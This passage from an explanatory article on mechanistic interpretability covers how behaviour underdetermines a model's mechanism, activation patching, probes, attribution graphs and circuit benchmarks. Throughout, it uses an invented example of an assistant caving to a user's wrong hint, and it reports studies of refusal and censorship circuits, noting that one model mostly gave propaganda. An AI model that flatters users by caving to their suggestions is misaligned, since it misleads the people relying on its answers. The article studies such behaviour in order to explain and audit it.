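Here $w_a$ is the share of trials that the experimenter spends on kind $a$, and $\theta'$ ranges over the rival mechanisms, meaning all those that would make the claim false. The formula gives the mix of trials that provides the most evidence against whichever rival is hardest to distinguish from the truth under that mix.

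He and colleagues prove that when $D^*$ is positive, any certificate that is sure to eventually assert the claim needs at least $\log(1/\alpha)/D^*$ trials on average. Roughly, an error level of $\alpha = 0.05$ requires evidence of about 20 to 1, or 3.0 nats, and each trial supplies $D^*$ nats on average.

In the invented example, take the claim that caving with the old head blocked is below 0.50, and suppose the model under test is the old-head model. The true rate is 0.05, and the nearest rate that would make the claim false is 0.50. The information distance for blocked trials is therefore

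$$0.05 \log\frac{0.05}{0.50} + 0.95 \log\frac{0.95}{0.50} \approx 0.49$$

Dividing 3.0 by 0.49 gives a minimum average of about six trials. So few can be enough because each answer without caving multiplies the odds in favour of the old-head model by 0.95/0.50, or 1.9, and five in a row bring them to about 25 to 1. An answer with caving divides the odds by ten, so a test that stops at 20 to 1 takes between six and seven trials on average.

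Supporting the stronger claim that blocked caving is below 0.10 takes more trials, because the researcher must rule out a rate of 0.10, which is hard to tell from 0.05. The distance between the rates drops to about 0.017 nats, so the minimum rises to about 180 trials.

Without the block, each model caves with probability 0.70, so no answer changes the odds. If only behavioural trials are available, $D^*$ is zero. He and colleagues prove that in this case a certificate asserts even a true claim with probability at most $\alpha$, at any sample size. This is because any record of answers is equally probable for both models, so any decision rule returns "old-head model" equally often for both. A rule with an error level of 0.05 may return that result at most 5% of the time when testing the new-pathway model, so it also returns it at most 5% of the time when testing the old-head model, where that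 result is correct.

The formula gives a minimum, and real experiments usually exceed it because the experimenter has to learn the probabilities along the way. He and colleagues describe a method that starts with no knowledge of the mechanism and approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero. In one of their simulations, at an error level of about 0.05, the method needed 4.65 times the minimum.

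### Equal accuracy, different circuits

The two caving models agree because the example assumes they do. He and colleagues also constructed a pair of small networks whose agreement they could prove. One is *recurrent*, meaning that its units feed back into one another. Each of its four units takes the other three as input and computes whether an odd number of them are on, correctly 78% to 85% of the time. The other is a *feed-forward* chain, in which signals travel one way and each unit copies the one before it with 69.7% reliability. The experimenter sets one unit as the input and reads the output two steps later.

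In both networks, the output matches the input with probability 0.578, whatever state the other units start in. In the chain, two copying steps preserve the input if both are correct or both are wrong, which has probability 0.697² + 0.303², or about 0.578. In the recurrent network, the signal spreads through the three other units and returns to the first.

The networks differ in *integrated information*, which measures how much of a system's causal power over its own past and future states is lost when it is cut into parts in the least damaging way. The measure comes from a contested theory of consciousness, but it is useful here because it depends on internal structure. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. Outputs at this delay can't distinguish the two networks. Recording one interior unit identifies the network with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and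 recording all four reaches the same odds after about four trials.

He and colleagues show that the construction works for every recurrent network of this type. It makes a copy of the network for each time step and has each copy feed the next, which produces a feed-forward network with the same outputs at any one chosen delay. The first premise of the argument therefore holds for this whole class of networks.

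To study whether ordinary training produces such differences, He et al. replaced the activations of a few components at a time with activations from an input that requires a different answer. If the answer switched in more than 90% of trials, they counted that set of components as sufficient. The "circuit size" is the number of components in the smallest sufficient set.

| Networks | Task | Accuracy | Circuit size |
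|---|---|---|---|
| 30 small recurrent networks | whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even | 100% | 2 units in ten networks, 3 in nineteen, 4 in one |
| GPT-2 small | indirect object identification | 99.6% | 3 heads |
| five GPT-2-sized models with different random seeds | indirect object identification | 98.9% to 99.8% | 2 heads in each |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | capital cities | 100% | 3 heads |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | capital cities | 100% | 2 heads |
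| Qwen2.5 3B | capital cities | 100% | 3 heads |

For the Qwen models, these counts are exact at an error level of 0.05 for each claim. In the 3B model, it took 100 interventions to show that three heads suffice, since one successful set is enough, and more than 330,000 to show that two do not, since every pair had to fail. The pattern also does not depend on the 90% threshold. At 50%, the three models need two, one and two heads, and at 95% they need three, two and three.

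The GPT-2 results are more sensitive to the choice of threshold. The five models, which differ only in their random seed, all need two heads at the 90% threshold. At 95%, three of them still need two heads and the other two need three. But the best pair switches the answer 90.5% of the time in the weakest model and 97.5% in the strongest, so a fairly small difference in how well a pair works determines whether a model needs two heads or three. Each of the five pairs also has one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, which suggests that the models learned related solutions.

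Circuits of different sizes differ in implementation but may still use the same algorithm. One model may use two heads for a task and another three, for example, because the second divides the same work among more heads. By the standard in *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, such differences do not show multiple realisation, since a single account of the mechanism might cover all the models.

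These results show that accuracy is a poor guide to what is happening inside a model, including over the course of training. In one of the seed models, the circuit size at the 95% threshold went from two to three and back during the last 250,000 of 400,000 training steps, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%. A model can therefore change internally between two checkpoints even if its measured behaviour stays flat.

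Examining a network's internals does not guarantee that we can identify its mechanism either. When He and colleagues left one unit of a four-unit network unrecorded, one-step recordings of the other three were compatible with any value of integrated information from zero to 1.13 bits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports that even with interventions, several circuits or algorithms can fit the same behaviour.

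### Training does not pick at random

Even if many networks could produce the same behaviour, training might reliably arrive at the same one. Putnam considered a similar possibility for pain. He noted that octopuses and mammals evolved their eyes separately and from different kinds of cells, yet the structures are nearly identical. He allowed that evolution might likewise produce the same physical basis for pain wherever pain evolves, though he thought this an ambitious hypothesis.

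Some of He and colleagues' results suggest that training produces a narrower group of networks than all those that could do the task. Of the 30 recurrent networks, 29 had a circuit of two or three units, and the five models trained from different seeds used pairs of attention heads in similar places.

Knowing which mechanisms earlier models used helps researchers decide what to expect before they test a new one, but it doesn't make behavioural tests any more informative. Suppose researchers have examined ten earlier assistants with the same training recipe as the two in the invented example, and nine relied on the old head. The odds that the next one does too are about 9 to 1. If that model then caves 70% of the time, the odds don't change, because both mechanisms produce exactly that rate.

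Odds of 9 to 1 may be good enough for some purposes, but such expectations can fail even for models in the same family. Qwen2.5 0.5B and 3B each need three heads to recall capital cities, so it would be natural to guess that the 1.5B model also needs three, but it needs two.

### Testing more widely

In practice, two mechanisms will rarely agree on every possible input. Suppose the old head in the invented example responds only when the user names an option letter, while the new pathway responds to any sign of confidence. A prompt such as "I'm pretty sure it's the one about mitochondria" would then produce more caving in the new-pathway model, and behavioural trials would have a positive information distance after all. Wang and colleagues ran a test of this type when they added a sentence about Mary. The matched networks studied by He and colleagues are just as easy to distinguish. Their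 outputs agree at a delay of two steps, but the probability of a given output differs by as much as 0.48 after one step and 0.07 after three.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) goes further and calls the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches misleading at best. It draws on philosophers who hold that researchers need behavioural data to sketch a plausible mechanism. In the case of caving, researchers would have had little reason to look for a head that carries the user's suggestion if they hadn't first noticed that models give in to suggestions.

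Well-chosen prompts can therefore rule out many explanations, but they are hard to choose. To design the mitochondria prompt, a researcher must already suspect that one mechanism depends on letters and the other on confidence. Random prompts might never include a case that distinguishes the two. Even a test that does so provides little evidence about a third mechanism that no one has thought of.

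Behavioural results also tend to reveal more about the algorithm than about the parts that carry it out. If the model caves only when the user names a letter, it probably uses the letter in some way, but the result does not show which head reads it. If the old head and the new pathway both copy the letter, they may respond identically to every possible hint. The researcher would then have to block one of them to find out which is at work.

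### Predicting behaviour without the implementation

One could also accept the argument but deny that it matters much. People predict one another well from goals and preferences, without knowing anything about neurons. If a similar account could predict what a model will do after a given course of training, a developer might not need to know which components are responsible. Fodor's view of the sciences gives this some support, because it allows reliable laws about behaviour to hold across quite different mechanisms.

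Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on agents much simpler than language models. They used reinforcement learning to train 298 small image-processing networks to find an object, such as a red cross, in a maze. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others were trained on one goal and then a second. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 276 pairs of objects, tested with 100 runs per pair, included colours and shapes that had never been goals.

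The agents' choices turned out to be fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the probability of choosing object A over object B as

$$\sigma\big(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. In the 108 agents trained without a distracting second object, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining ones. Nothing in the training had required such consistency, since those agents had only ever seen one object at a time.

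That result still relies on watching each trained agent. Brown and Young's main method, *latent policy gradients*, predicts an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It describes the agent by ten numbers, $w$, and gives an object with features $\phi$ (its colour and shape) the value $\phi \cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ determines how strongly training affects each feature and how far it spills over to others. When there is no distractor, a stage of training on a goal with features $\phi_g$ changes the ten numbers from $w_0$ to approximately

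$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi_g \cdot S w_0}{\|S^\top \phi_g\|^2}\, S^\top \phi_g$$

Training raises the goal's value until it reaches a target, $1/\tau$, and the next stage starts from there. This explains an effect Brown and Young saw in the agents. Suppose an agent first learns to seek red crosses and then red rings. When the second stage starts, red already gives the new goal a high value, so the numerator is small and the ring shape gains little.

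Brown and Young did not need to look inside the agents' networks, which have 4.8 million parameters each. They fitted the method's 57 adjustable numbers once for all the agents. After being fitted on agents with a single stage of training, the method predicted the preferences of two-stage agents better than any alternative Brown and Young tried. A version that used only the last stage did worse, so training history clearly mattered. The order of the stages mattered less than one might expect, since a version that ignored it did almost as well as the full method.

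The evidence so far comes from one architecture and one kind of task, with one random seed per agent and at most two stages of training. Brown and Young present their work as groundwork for understanding larger systems. They also assume that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes but may not apply to an assistant's reasons for agreeing with a user.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, also raise a philosophical worry about accounts that rely on goals. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on the researcher's choice of formal model. They discuss a definition on which a mouse has the goal of eating cheese to the extent that this goal predicts its movements. In a maze without cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any other, so the definition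 cannot distinguish a mouse that wants cheese from one that doesn't. It is also unclear whether the goal is this piece of cheese, any cheese or just relief from hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard raise similar doubts about attempts to find goals in a network's activations. Their criticism does little to weaken Brown and Young's predictions, because a score can help predict which object an agent will choose even if there is no fact about what the agent really wants.

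An account based only on the two caving models' outputs would produce the same forecast for both. That forecast would be right as long as people only sent the models prompts, but it could be wrong if someone changed the networks directly. For example, if a developer disabled the old head, the account would still produce one forecast for both models, although their caving rates would be 0.05 and 0.50. A researcher could add the results of such interventions to the account, but it would then include facts about the implementation that someone had to discover by experimenting on the components.

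## What a circuit-level explanation must show

Blocking one head was enough to tell the two invented caving models apart because only two mechanisms were possible, and the researcher already knew which head to block. A real assistant with about 8 billion parameters has a thousand or more attention heads, and it comes with no list of possible mechanisms. To get from "this model caves after a hint" to "these components make it cave", a researcher needs:

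1. a precise measure of the behaviour on matched pairs of prompts
2. a set of candidate components
3. causal tests, in which changing those components changes the measure
4. the order in which the components influence one another
5. results on prompts that played no part in finding the circuit
6. controls, such as removing the same number of randomly chosen components
7. an effect on the text that the model generates

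### Measuring the effect of one component

A convenient measure of caving is the logit of the hinted option B minus the logit of the correct option C. The matched prompts are the same question with and without the sentence "I think the answer is B". Researchers usually call the prompt that brings out the behaviour *clean* and its counterpart *corrupted*, so here the clean prompt is the one with the hint.

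Suppose the difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one. The researcher now runs the corrupted prompt but gives one head the output it had on the clean prompt, and the difference rises to 1.8. The normalised patching effect is

$$\frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{1.8 - (-1.0)}{3.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{2.8}{4.0} = 0.70$$

The head's output alone restores 70% of the hint's effect on this measure. An effect of 0.20 would have raised the difference only to −0.2, and the model would still have answered C. Measuring logits can therefore detect influences that are too small to change the answer.

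Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests *sufficiency*, or how much of the behaviour the component can restore. The reverse patch, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests *necessity*, or how much of the behaviour disappears without the component's usual output. If the necessity experiment also gave 1.8, the formula would again return 0.70, but it would mean that 70% of the effect survived and 30% was lost. A reported patching effect is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher states the direction of the patch. The effects of different heads need not add up to 1. Two heads that carry the same information might each restore 0.70, and the model might do nearly as well if only one of them were removed.

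The result also depends on the corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues averaged activations over prompts with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition. If they had averaged over the original sentences instead, the average would still have contained the information that some name occurs twice, and a head that detects repetition would have looked unimportant. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms: the counterfactual prompt largely defines the task. If it swaps one name for a random name, the experiment is about preferring the correct name to a random one, which is different from producing the correct name.

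### What a probe can find

Researchers often look for candidates by training a probe on the network's internal states and seeing where it succeeds. Frank's March 2026 paper on political censorship shows that this success can be weak evidence. His probes separated politically sensitive prompts from matched controls with 100% accuracy in all nine models, at every layer he examined. In Qwen3-8B, probes also scored 100% at telling food prompts from technology prompts. Even after he shuffled the political labels at random, they scored 100% at every layer he tested from the third onwards.

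Frank's 48 training prompts were points in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where a flat boundary can almost always divide 48 points into any two groups. Perfect accuracy on those prompts was therefore to be expected, whatever the labels meant. Similarly, a straight line can divide three points in a plane into any two groups, provided that the points do not all lie on one line.

Held-out prompts make the test informative. Frank divided the prompts into six parts, trained the probe on five and tested it on the sixth. Accuracy ranged from 73% to 100% across eight models with the true labels, and fell to about 50%, which is chance, when the labels were shuffled. In a harder version, he held out every prompt in one political category, such as Tibet, and tested the probe on those. Average accuracy at each model's best layer was between 93.8% and 100%. A probe that had only learned to recognise five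 separate topics should not do this well on a sixth, so the states probably contain something that the political topics share.

These figures are somewhat inflated because Frank chose the best layer after seeing the scores. When he averaged over a fixed band of middle and later layers, GLM-4-9B fell from 94.8% to 78.8% and Phi-4-mini from 99.0% to 83.3%, though most other models changed little. The test sets are also very small, with two to eight prompts per category, and the category sizes Frank lists add up to 24 prompts instead of 48.

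Even a perfect held-out score would show only that the information is present in the network. The probe is the researcher's classifier, and the network itself may not use that information. Probes on Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B both scored above 94% on the held-out categories, but one model mostly gave propaganda and the other mostly gave accurate answers.

### Heads that matter but barely touch the output

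Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each head adds directly to the final logits. For refusal, the quantity is

$$a_h = \Delta_h \cdot (u_{\text{refuse}} - u_{\text{answer}})$$

Here $\Delta_h$ is what head $h$ adds to the stream at the last token, and each $u$ is the vector the network uses to compute one token's logit, ignoring the final normalisation. This method is called *direct logit attribution*. It takes little compute, since one run gives a value for every head, but it omits any effect a head has through later components.

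*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, April 2026) shows that ranking attention heads by their direct contribution to a behaviour can understate a head's importance. Frank compared sensitive prompts with matched controls in Qwen3-8B and ranked all 1,152 heads by the size of their direct contribution to refusing. The layer 17 head that he eventually identified as the best candidate for triggering refusal ranked 149th on a set of 24 prompt pairs and 292nd on a larger set of 120, so testing only the top 100 heads would have missed it.

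Frank found this head by *interchange*, the same operation as activation patching. He swapped a head's output between a sensitive prompt and its matched control, then measured the change in the probability of the control's continuation. The model assigns this continuation a lower probability after the sensitive prompt than after the control, and the gap is the effect to be explained. To measure necessity, he replaced the layer-17 head's output on the sensitive prompt with its output on the control, which closed 1.13% of the gap. To measure sufficiency, he inserted the head's sensitive-prompt output into the control run, which reproduced 0.34% of the gap.

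These effects are small but unlikely to be noise. Frank multiplied the two and compared the product with 10,000 simulated results in which he randomly flipped the signs of the measured differences. None was as large, even when he took the best of all ten heads he tested. The bigger limitation is that he tested only ten. He chose them with an earlier screen and did not run the interchange on the other 1,142, so a stronger trigger could exist among them.

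The interchange also doesn't show what the head acts on. To find out, Frank disabled it and measured six later heads that contribute to refusal. The direct contributions of five of them shrank. A head in layer 17 can influence one in layer 22, but not the other way round, so the result gives an order of influence. Wang and colleagues established a similar order for the drink sentence, where four middle heads act by changing what later heads attend to. In both cases, a list of heads without their connections would have left out most of the explanation.

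Running an interchange on every component takes at least one extra run per component and prompt pair. A popular shortcut, *attribution patching*, estimates all of the effects at once:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{patched}} - a_{\text{original}}) \cdot \nabla_a m$$

Attribution patching estimates a component's effect by multiplying the change in its activation $a$ between two prompts by the gradient of the measure $m$, which is how fast $m$ responds to a small change in $a$. The estimate is approximate because it treats the network as linear, which it isn't. A more accurate version averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Unlike direct logit attribution, both versions include effects that pass through later components.

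### Five requirements that can come apart

Necessity and sufficiency apply to a single head or to a whole circuit. Wang and colleagues set three further requirements for circuits. Let $F(M)$ be the average logit difference of the full model and $F(C)$ that of the circuit when everything outside it is held at an average. For a set $K$ of the circuit's components, $C \setminus K$ and $M \setminus K$ are the circuit and the model without those components.

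- *Faithfulness*: the circuit alone performs like the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. This is close to sufficiency for the circuit as a whole.
- *Completeness*: the circuit and the model stay alike when the same parts are missing from both, so $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every $K$.
- *Minimality*: every component $v$ in the circuit matters in some condition, so there is a $K$ for which also removing $v$ changes $F(C \setminus K)$ substantially.

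Wang and colleagues illustrate these requirements with an imaginary model that contains two identical chains of components, either of which can do the whole task. The table applies the requirements, plus necessity, to three candidate circuits in that model.

| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Necessary | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one chain | yes | no | no | yes |
| both chains | yes | yes | yes | yes |
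| the whole model, including unused parts | yes | yes | yes | no |

If a model has two chains of components that can each produce a behaviour, a circuit containing only one of them is faithful, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own. That chain is not necessary, because the model can still use the other chain when it is removed. The circuit is also incomplete, because removing the chain leaves the circuit empty and unable to do the task, while the full model can still do it.

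GPT-2 small turned out to be close to this imaginary model. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the heads that normally copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy it. They added eight of these backup heads to their circuit. The final circuit of 26 heads is minimal in that each head changes the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in some condition. It also seemed complete when they removed random sets of heads or a whole class at once. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the logit differences of the circuit and the model 3.09 apart, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit is not complete even though it is 87% faithful.

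Backup heads can also distort the ranking of candidates. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) scored the same heads for necessity. The backups scored 0.74 and the heads that normally do the copying scored only 0.14, because disabling the normal copiers activates the backups, which hides the damage. When they held sets of later components at their values on the ordinary prompt to stop them from compensating, the normal copiers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Philosophers of causation illustrate the same problem with two children who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if she had not thrown, so asking only whether the bottle would have survived without her throw leads to the wrong conclusion that she didn't cause it to break.

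All of these scores depend on what replaces the removed activations. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test that keeps 67 named heads at the position where the model answers and replaces every other head's output there. When the replacements were averages over ordinary text, the model's margin in favour of the correct answer fell from +1.13 nats to about −0.8, so the named heads preserved none of that margin. They may still be the right heads, because averages over ordinary text may lack things that every prompt in the task has in common, and later components may depend on those things.

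### New prompts and small samples

A circuit can fit the prompts on which researchers found it and fail on close relatives. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this on GPT-2 and indirect object identification, using circuits selected by attribution patching, each with 5% of the model's connections. Faithfulness is usually scaled so that 0 is the score with every component replaced and 1 is the score of the intact model, which makes a negative score worse than replacing every component. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three people, so it was poor even on the sentences where it was found. But a circuit found on sentences with letters in place of names scored 0.40 on its own sentences and 0.42 on the ordinary ones, which shows that transfer is possible.

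Even when the prompts are of the right kind, there may be too few of them. Suppose a set of heads counts as sufficient if patching it switches the answer more than 90% of the time, and the true rate for some set is 89.5%. In a sample of 100 prompts, that set has about a 39% chance of switching more than 90 answers and wrongly passing the test. Testing many sets and reporting the best one makes a false pass more likely.

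He and colleagues measured how often this happens in six models of GPT-2 size, whose true rates they had calculated on a fixed population of 2,048 prompt pairs. They set the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true rate, so that the claim "some set of this size passes" was always false. When they tested the claim on a sample of 100 prompts, they wrongly accepted it 38% of the time. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted it 16% of the time.

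Certifying a claim only once the evidence is strong enough is much safer. At a 5% error level, this approach certified none of the false claims in 3,600 audits of these models. For a claim about a set of heads, the information distance shrinks with the square of the gap to the threshold, so a claim half as far from the threshold needs about four times as many trials.

He and colleagues then applied the method to seven instruction-tuned models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. The tasks were indirect object identification, capital cities and multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, they searched for promising sets of heads and ran a pilot. Before the main experiment, they registered each claim, the sets it covered and the predicted number of interventions. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and 89% of these counts fell within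 the registered 80% prediction interval. Each certified set also passed its threshold on a separate validation sample.

These claims all had the form "at most this many heads are enough", which usually takes much less computation to establish than the claim that no smaller set is enough. Ruling out every single head in a model took about a thousand interventions, and ruling out every pair took 100,000 or more. Neither type of claim establishes completeness or explains what the heads do. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead applies methods for proving properties of neural networks to the search for circuits, so its guarantees do not come from sampling.

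### Is it the circuit, or would any damage do?

Removing parts of a network tends to hurt it, whichever parts they are. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compared each circuit with a random set of the same size and the same mix of attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They defined necessity as

$$\frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

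Suppose a model scores 90%. Removing a comparable random set of components lowers the score to 80%, and removing the circuit lowers it to 20%. The circuit's necessity is then (80 − 20)/90, or 0.67, which excludes the 10 points lost to random damage. Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples of each of six tasks to find circuits in five models, then measured accuracy on 200 other examples. Most circuits made of heads and feed-forward blocks passed this test, and the main exceptions were circuits for logic puzzles.

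They then tested whether a circuit was specific to its task. For example, they removed the circuit for multiple-choice questions about colours and measured how much worse the model did at addition. With circuits found by the more accurate form of attribution patching, removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily, mainly in feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of them feed-forward blocks. Such a circuit contains parts that the task needs, but almost all other tasks need them too.

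Circuits made of individual neurons, by contrast, were specific to their task, but the neurons that mattered varied from one example to the next. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance by 29.4 points more than removing another task's. The neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for circuits of heads and blocks. Li and Subramani call this recurrence across examples *consistency*, and no level of detail they tried provided both consistency and specificity.

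A lack of specificity would be easy to overlook in an assistant. If disabling a set of components makes a model give in to users less often, it may also make the model worse at reading the prompt. The researcher needs to check that the model still answers questions without hints and still takes account of real evidence from a user. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a score of specificity that subtracts the average damage to other tasks from the damage to the task of interest.

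### From internal measures to generated text

A component can pass causal tests on an internal measure without visibly changing what the model writes. In Phi-4-mini, Frank found a head that plays a role similar to that of the layer-17 head in Qwen3-8B, with necessity and sufficiency both slightly above 3% of the gap. But the model refused all 30 test prompts both before and after he disabled this head.

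The two results are compatible. A response changes only when an alternative becomes more probable than the refusal, and a shift of a few per cent will rarely be enough if the model strongly favours refusing. Other components may also have compensated for the disabled head. Thirty prompts is also a small sample. If disabling the head stopped the model from refusing 9% of such prompts, a test of 30 would still show no change about 6% of the time. The internal measurements support the claim that the head contributes to refusal, but not that it controls refusal.

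Caving is easier to test in this respect, since the answer is a single letter and a logit difference that changes sign also changes the answer. For longer behaviours, such as correcting a user politely or giving a slanted account of an event, someone has to read what the model writes after the intervention, and the text may have changed in ways that nobody thought to measure.

### Features and attribution graphs

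Attention heads and feed-forward blocks are convenient units because the architecture supplies them, but each one may serve many purposes. Some researchers therefore build circuits from *features*, directions in a network's activations that ideally each stand for one concept. In 2025 Anthropic introduced a widely used method of this kind, which represents the computation behind a single prediction as an *attribution graph*. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) and *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describe how researchers build one:

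1. They train a *transcoder*, a substitute for the feed-forward blocks that approximates their output using a small number of active features. In Anthropic's cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's block and every later one.
2. For one chosen prompt, they replace the blocks with the transcoder and add an *error node* at each token and layer, which supplies the difference between the real output and the transcoder's approximation.
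3. They freeze each head's attention pattern and the scaling factors in the normalisation steps at the values they had on that prompt. What remains is simple enough for the direct influence of one feature on another to be a product of the first feature's output and a gradient.
4. They draw features, error nodes, input tokens and possible output tokens as the points of a graph, with influences as the connections, and remove the weak ones.

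Researchers call the substitute model from steps 2 and 3 a *local replacement model*, and they compute the graph from it. The error nodes guarantee that its output on the chosen prompt exactly matches the original model's, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. If the transcoder outputs 0.8 where the real block outputs 1.0, the error node adds the missing 0.2 without explaining where it came from.

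*CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for cross-layer transcoders, gives a rough idea of how much error nodes contribute in practice. On GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, its transcoders captured about 70% to 80% of the variance in the blocks' output. The replacement score was about 0.8, which means roughly that four fifths of the influence from the prompt to the output went through features rather than error nodes. "Graph completeness" was about 0.95, which means that little of the influence arriving at the graph's nodes came from errors. A high value does not imply completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense. Other feature circuits have done much worse. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* mentions work in which the circuits that researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, and removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model.

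Freezing attention leaves a further gap, which may be the most important one for explaining caving. A graph could show that information about "B" travels from the user's remark to the answer, but not why a head attended to the remark, because the attention pattern is an input to the analysis. If training has made a model cave by changing where its heads attend, the graph will show only the effects of that change.

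The graph also describes only one prompt. If a researcher switches off a feature, the error nodes keep their earlier values, although the real errors would have changed. Researchers therefore need to test the graph's predictions in the original network. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) similarly distinguishes *reconstruction*, how well a transcoder matches each block's output, from *replacement*, how closely the predictions of the whole substitute model match those of the original. The paper argues that replacement is what matters, since a good substitute should also respond to interventions as the original does.

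Finally, people usually have to group and name the features before a graph is readable. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to reduce this work with automatic clustering. Until such methods are reliable, two researchers could label the same graph differently, and most readers will remember the labels more than the rest of the explanation.

### Benchmarks

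For years, each new method came with its own tests, which made progress hard to judge. Mueller and colleagues tried to fix this with MIB, which provides fixed pairs of prompts for indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions. The main models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Final scores come from private test prompts, which for indirect object identification use names that do not appear in the public data.

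MIB's measure of faithfulness has the same form as the patching formula. It takes the logit difference for a circuit $C$, for the full model $N$, and for the model with every component replaced, $\varnothing$:

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Mueller and colleagues calculate $f$ for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarise the resulting curve in two ways. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line $f = 1$, and lower is better. A circuit with $f = 1.5$ improves the CPR but worsens the CMD, because it favours the correct answer more strongly than the model does. This can easily happen if a method leaves out components that work against the correct answer, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that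 lower the score of the name they attend to. On the name task in Gemma-2, the strongest baseline had a CPR of 3.20, so its circuits did the task well but did not match the model's behaviour closely. CMD is the more relevant score for explaining an unwanted behaviour, such as caving.

The best baseline overall was attribution patching with averaged gradients. In Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.01 on the name task, compared with 0.74 for random circuits, but 0.22 on the harder science questions. Success on the name task, the field's favourite, is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well elsewhere. The benchmark's other track tests methods for finding features corresponding to variables, such as the carried digit in addition. There, sparse autoencoder features did no better than ordinary neurons.

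Later progress has been uneven. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in which three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples. The entry that discarded these connections had excellent CMD scores on the name task, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, worse than a simple baseline's 0.09. The method in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) had the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method, which scores sets of components together so that backup components cannot mask their effects, beat a recent rival's published circuits on CMD, necessity and specificity.

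Methods with better scores can still find different circuits. Li and Subramani compared two leading methods on the same tasks, and their circuits shared only 23% of the components that appeared in either one. *CircuitKIT* (2026) makes such comparisons easier by putting thirteen discovery algorithms and six kinds of evaluation behind one interface.

None of MIB's tasks tests an assistant policy like refusing or caving, and its circuit track scores only whether a method has found the right components. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), existing benchmarks have largely omitted the next step, explaining what those components do. Such explanations are hard to score partly because researchers know the correct answer only for artificial networks they have built or trained to contain a given circuit. The review *Understanding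 AI from the Inside* (2026) lists as an open question whether mechanistic explanations of naturally trained models have an objective ground truth.

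## Whether a circuit found in one model is the only one

Researchers often write about "the" circuit for a task. This assumes that a given model has only one mechanism for each function, or nearly so, which Chen and colleagues call the *functional anisotropy hypothesis*. Benchmarks that reward the smallest circuit that still does the task make the same assumption. Li and Subramani compared two discovery methods and found that their circuits shared only 23% of their components. This gives some reason to doubt the assumption, but one of the methods could have been wrong. A better test is to search the same model again with the same method, and penalise the search for returning the same circuit.

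### Searching for a second circuit

Chen and colleagues ran this test on the roughly 32,500 connections between the components of GPT-2 small, using indirect object identification, the task about Mary, John and the drink. Their search leaves the model's weights alone and only decides which connections to keep:

1. Each connection $e$ gets an adjustable number $l_e$, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability that the connection stays in the circuit.
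2. Gradient descent adjusts these numbers to reduce three penalties: one for wrong answers from the circuit, one for keeping many connections, and one for leaving the rest of the model able to do the task.
3. The search starts again with a fourth penalty, which applies to connections in the circuit $R$ that it has already found.

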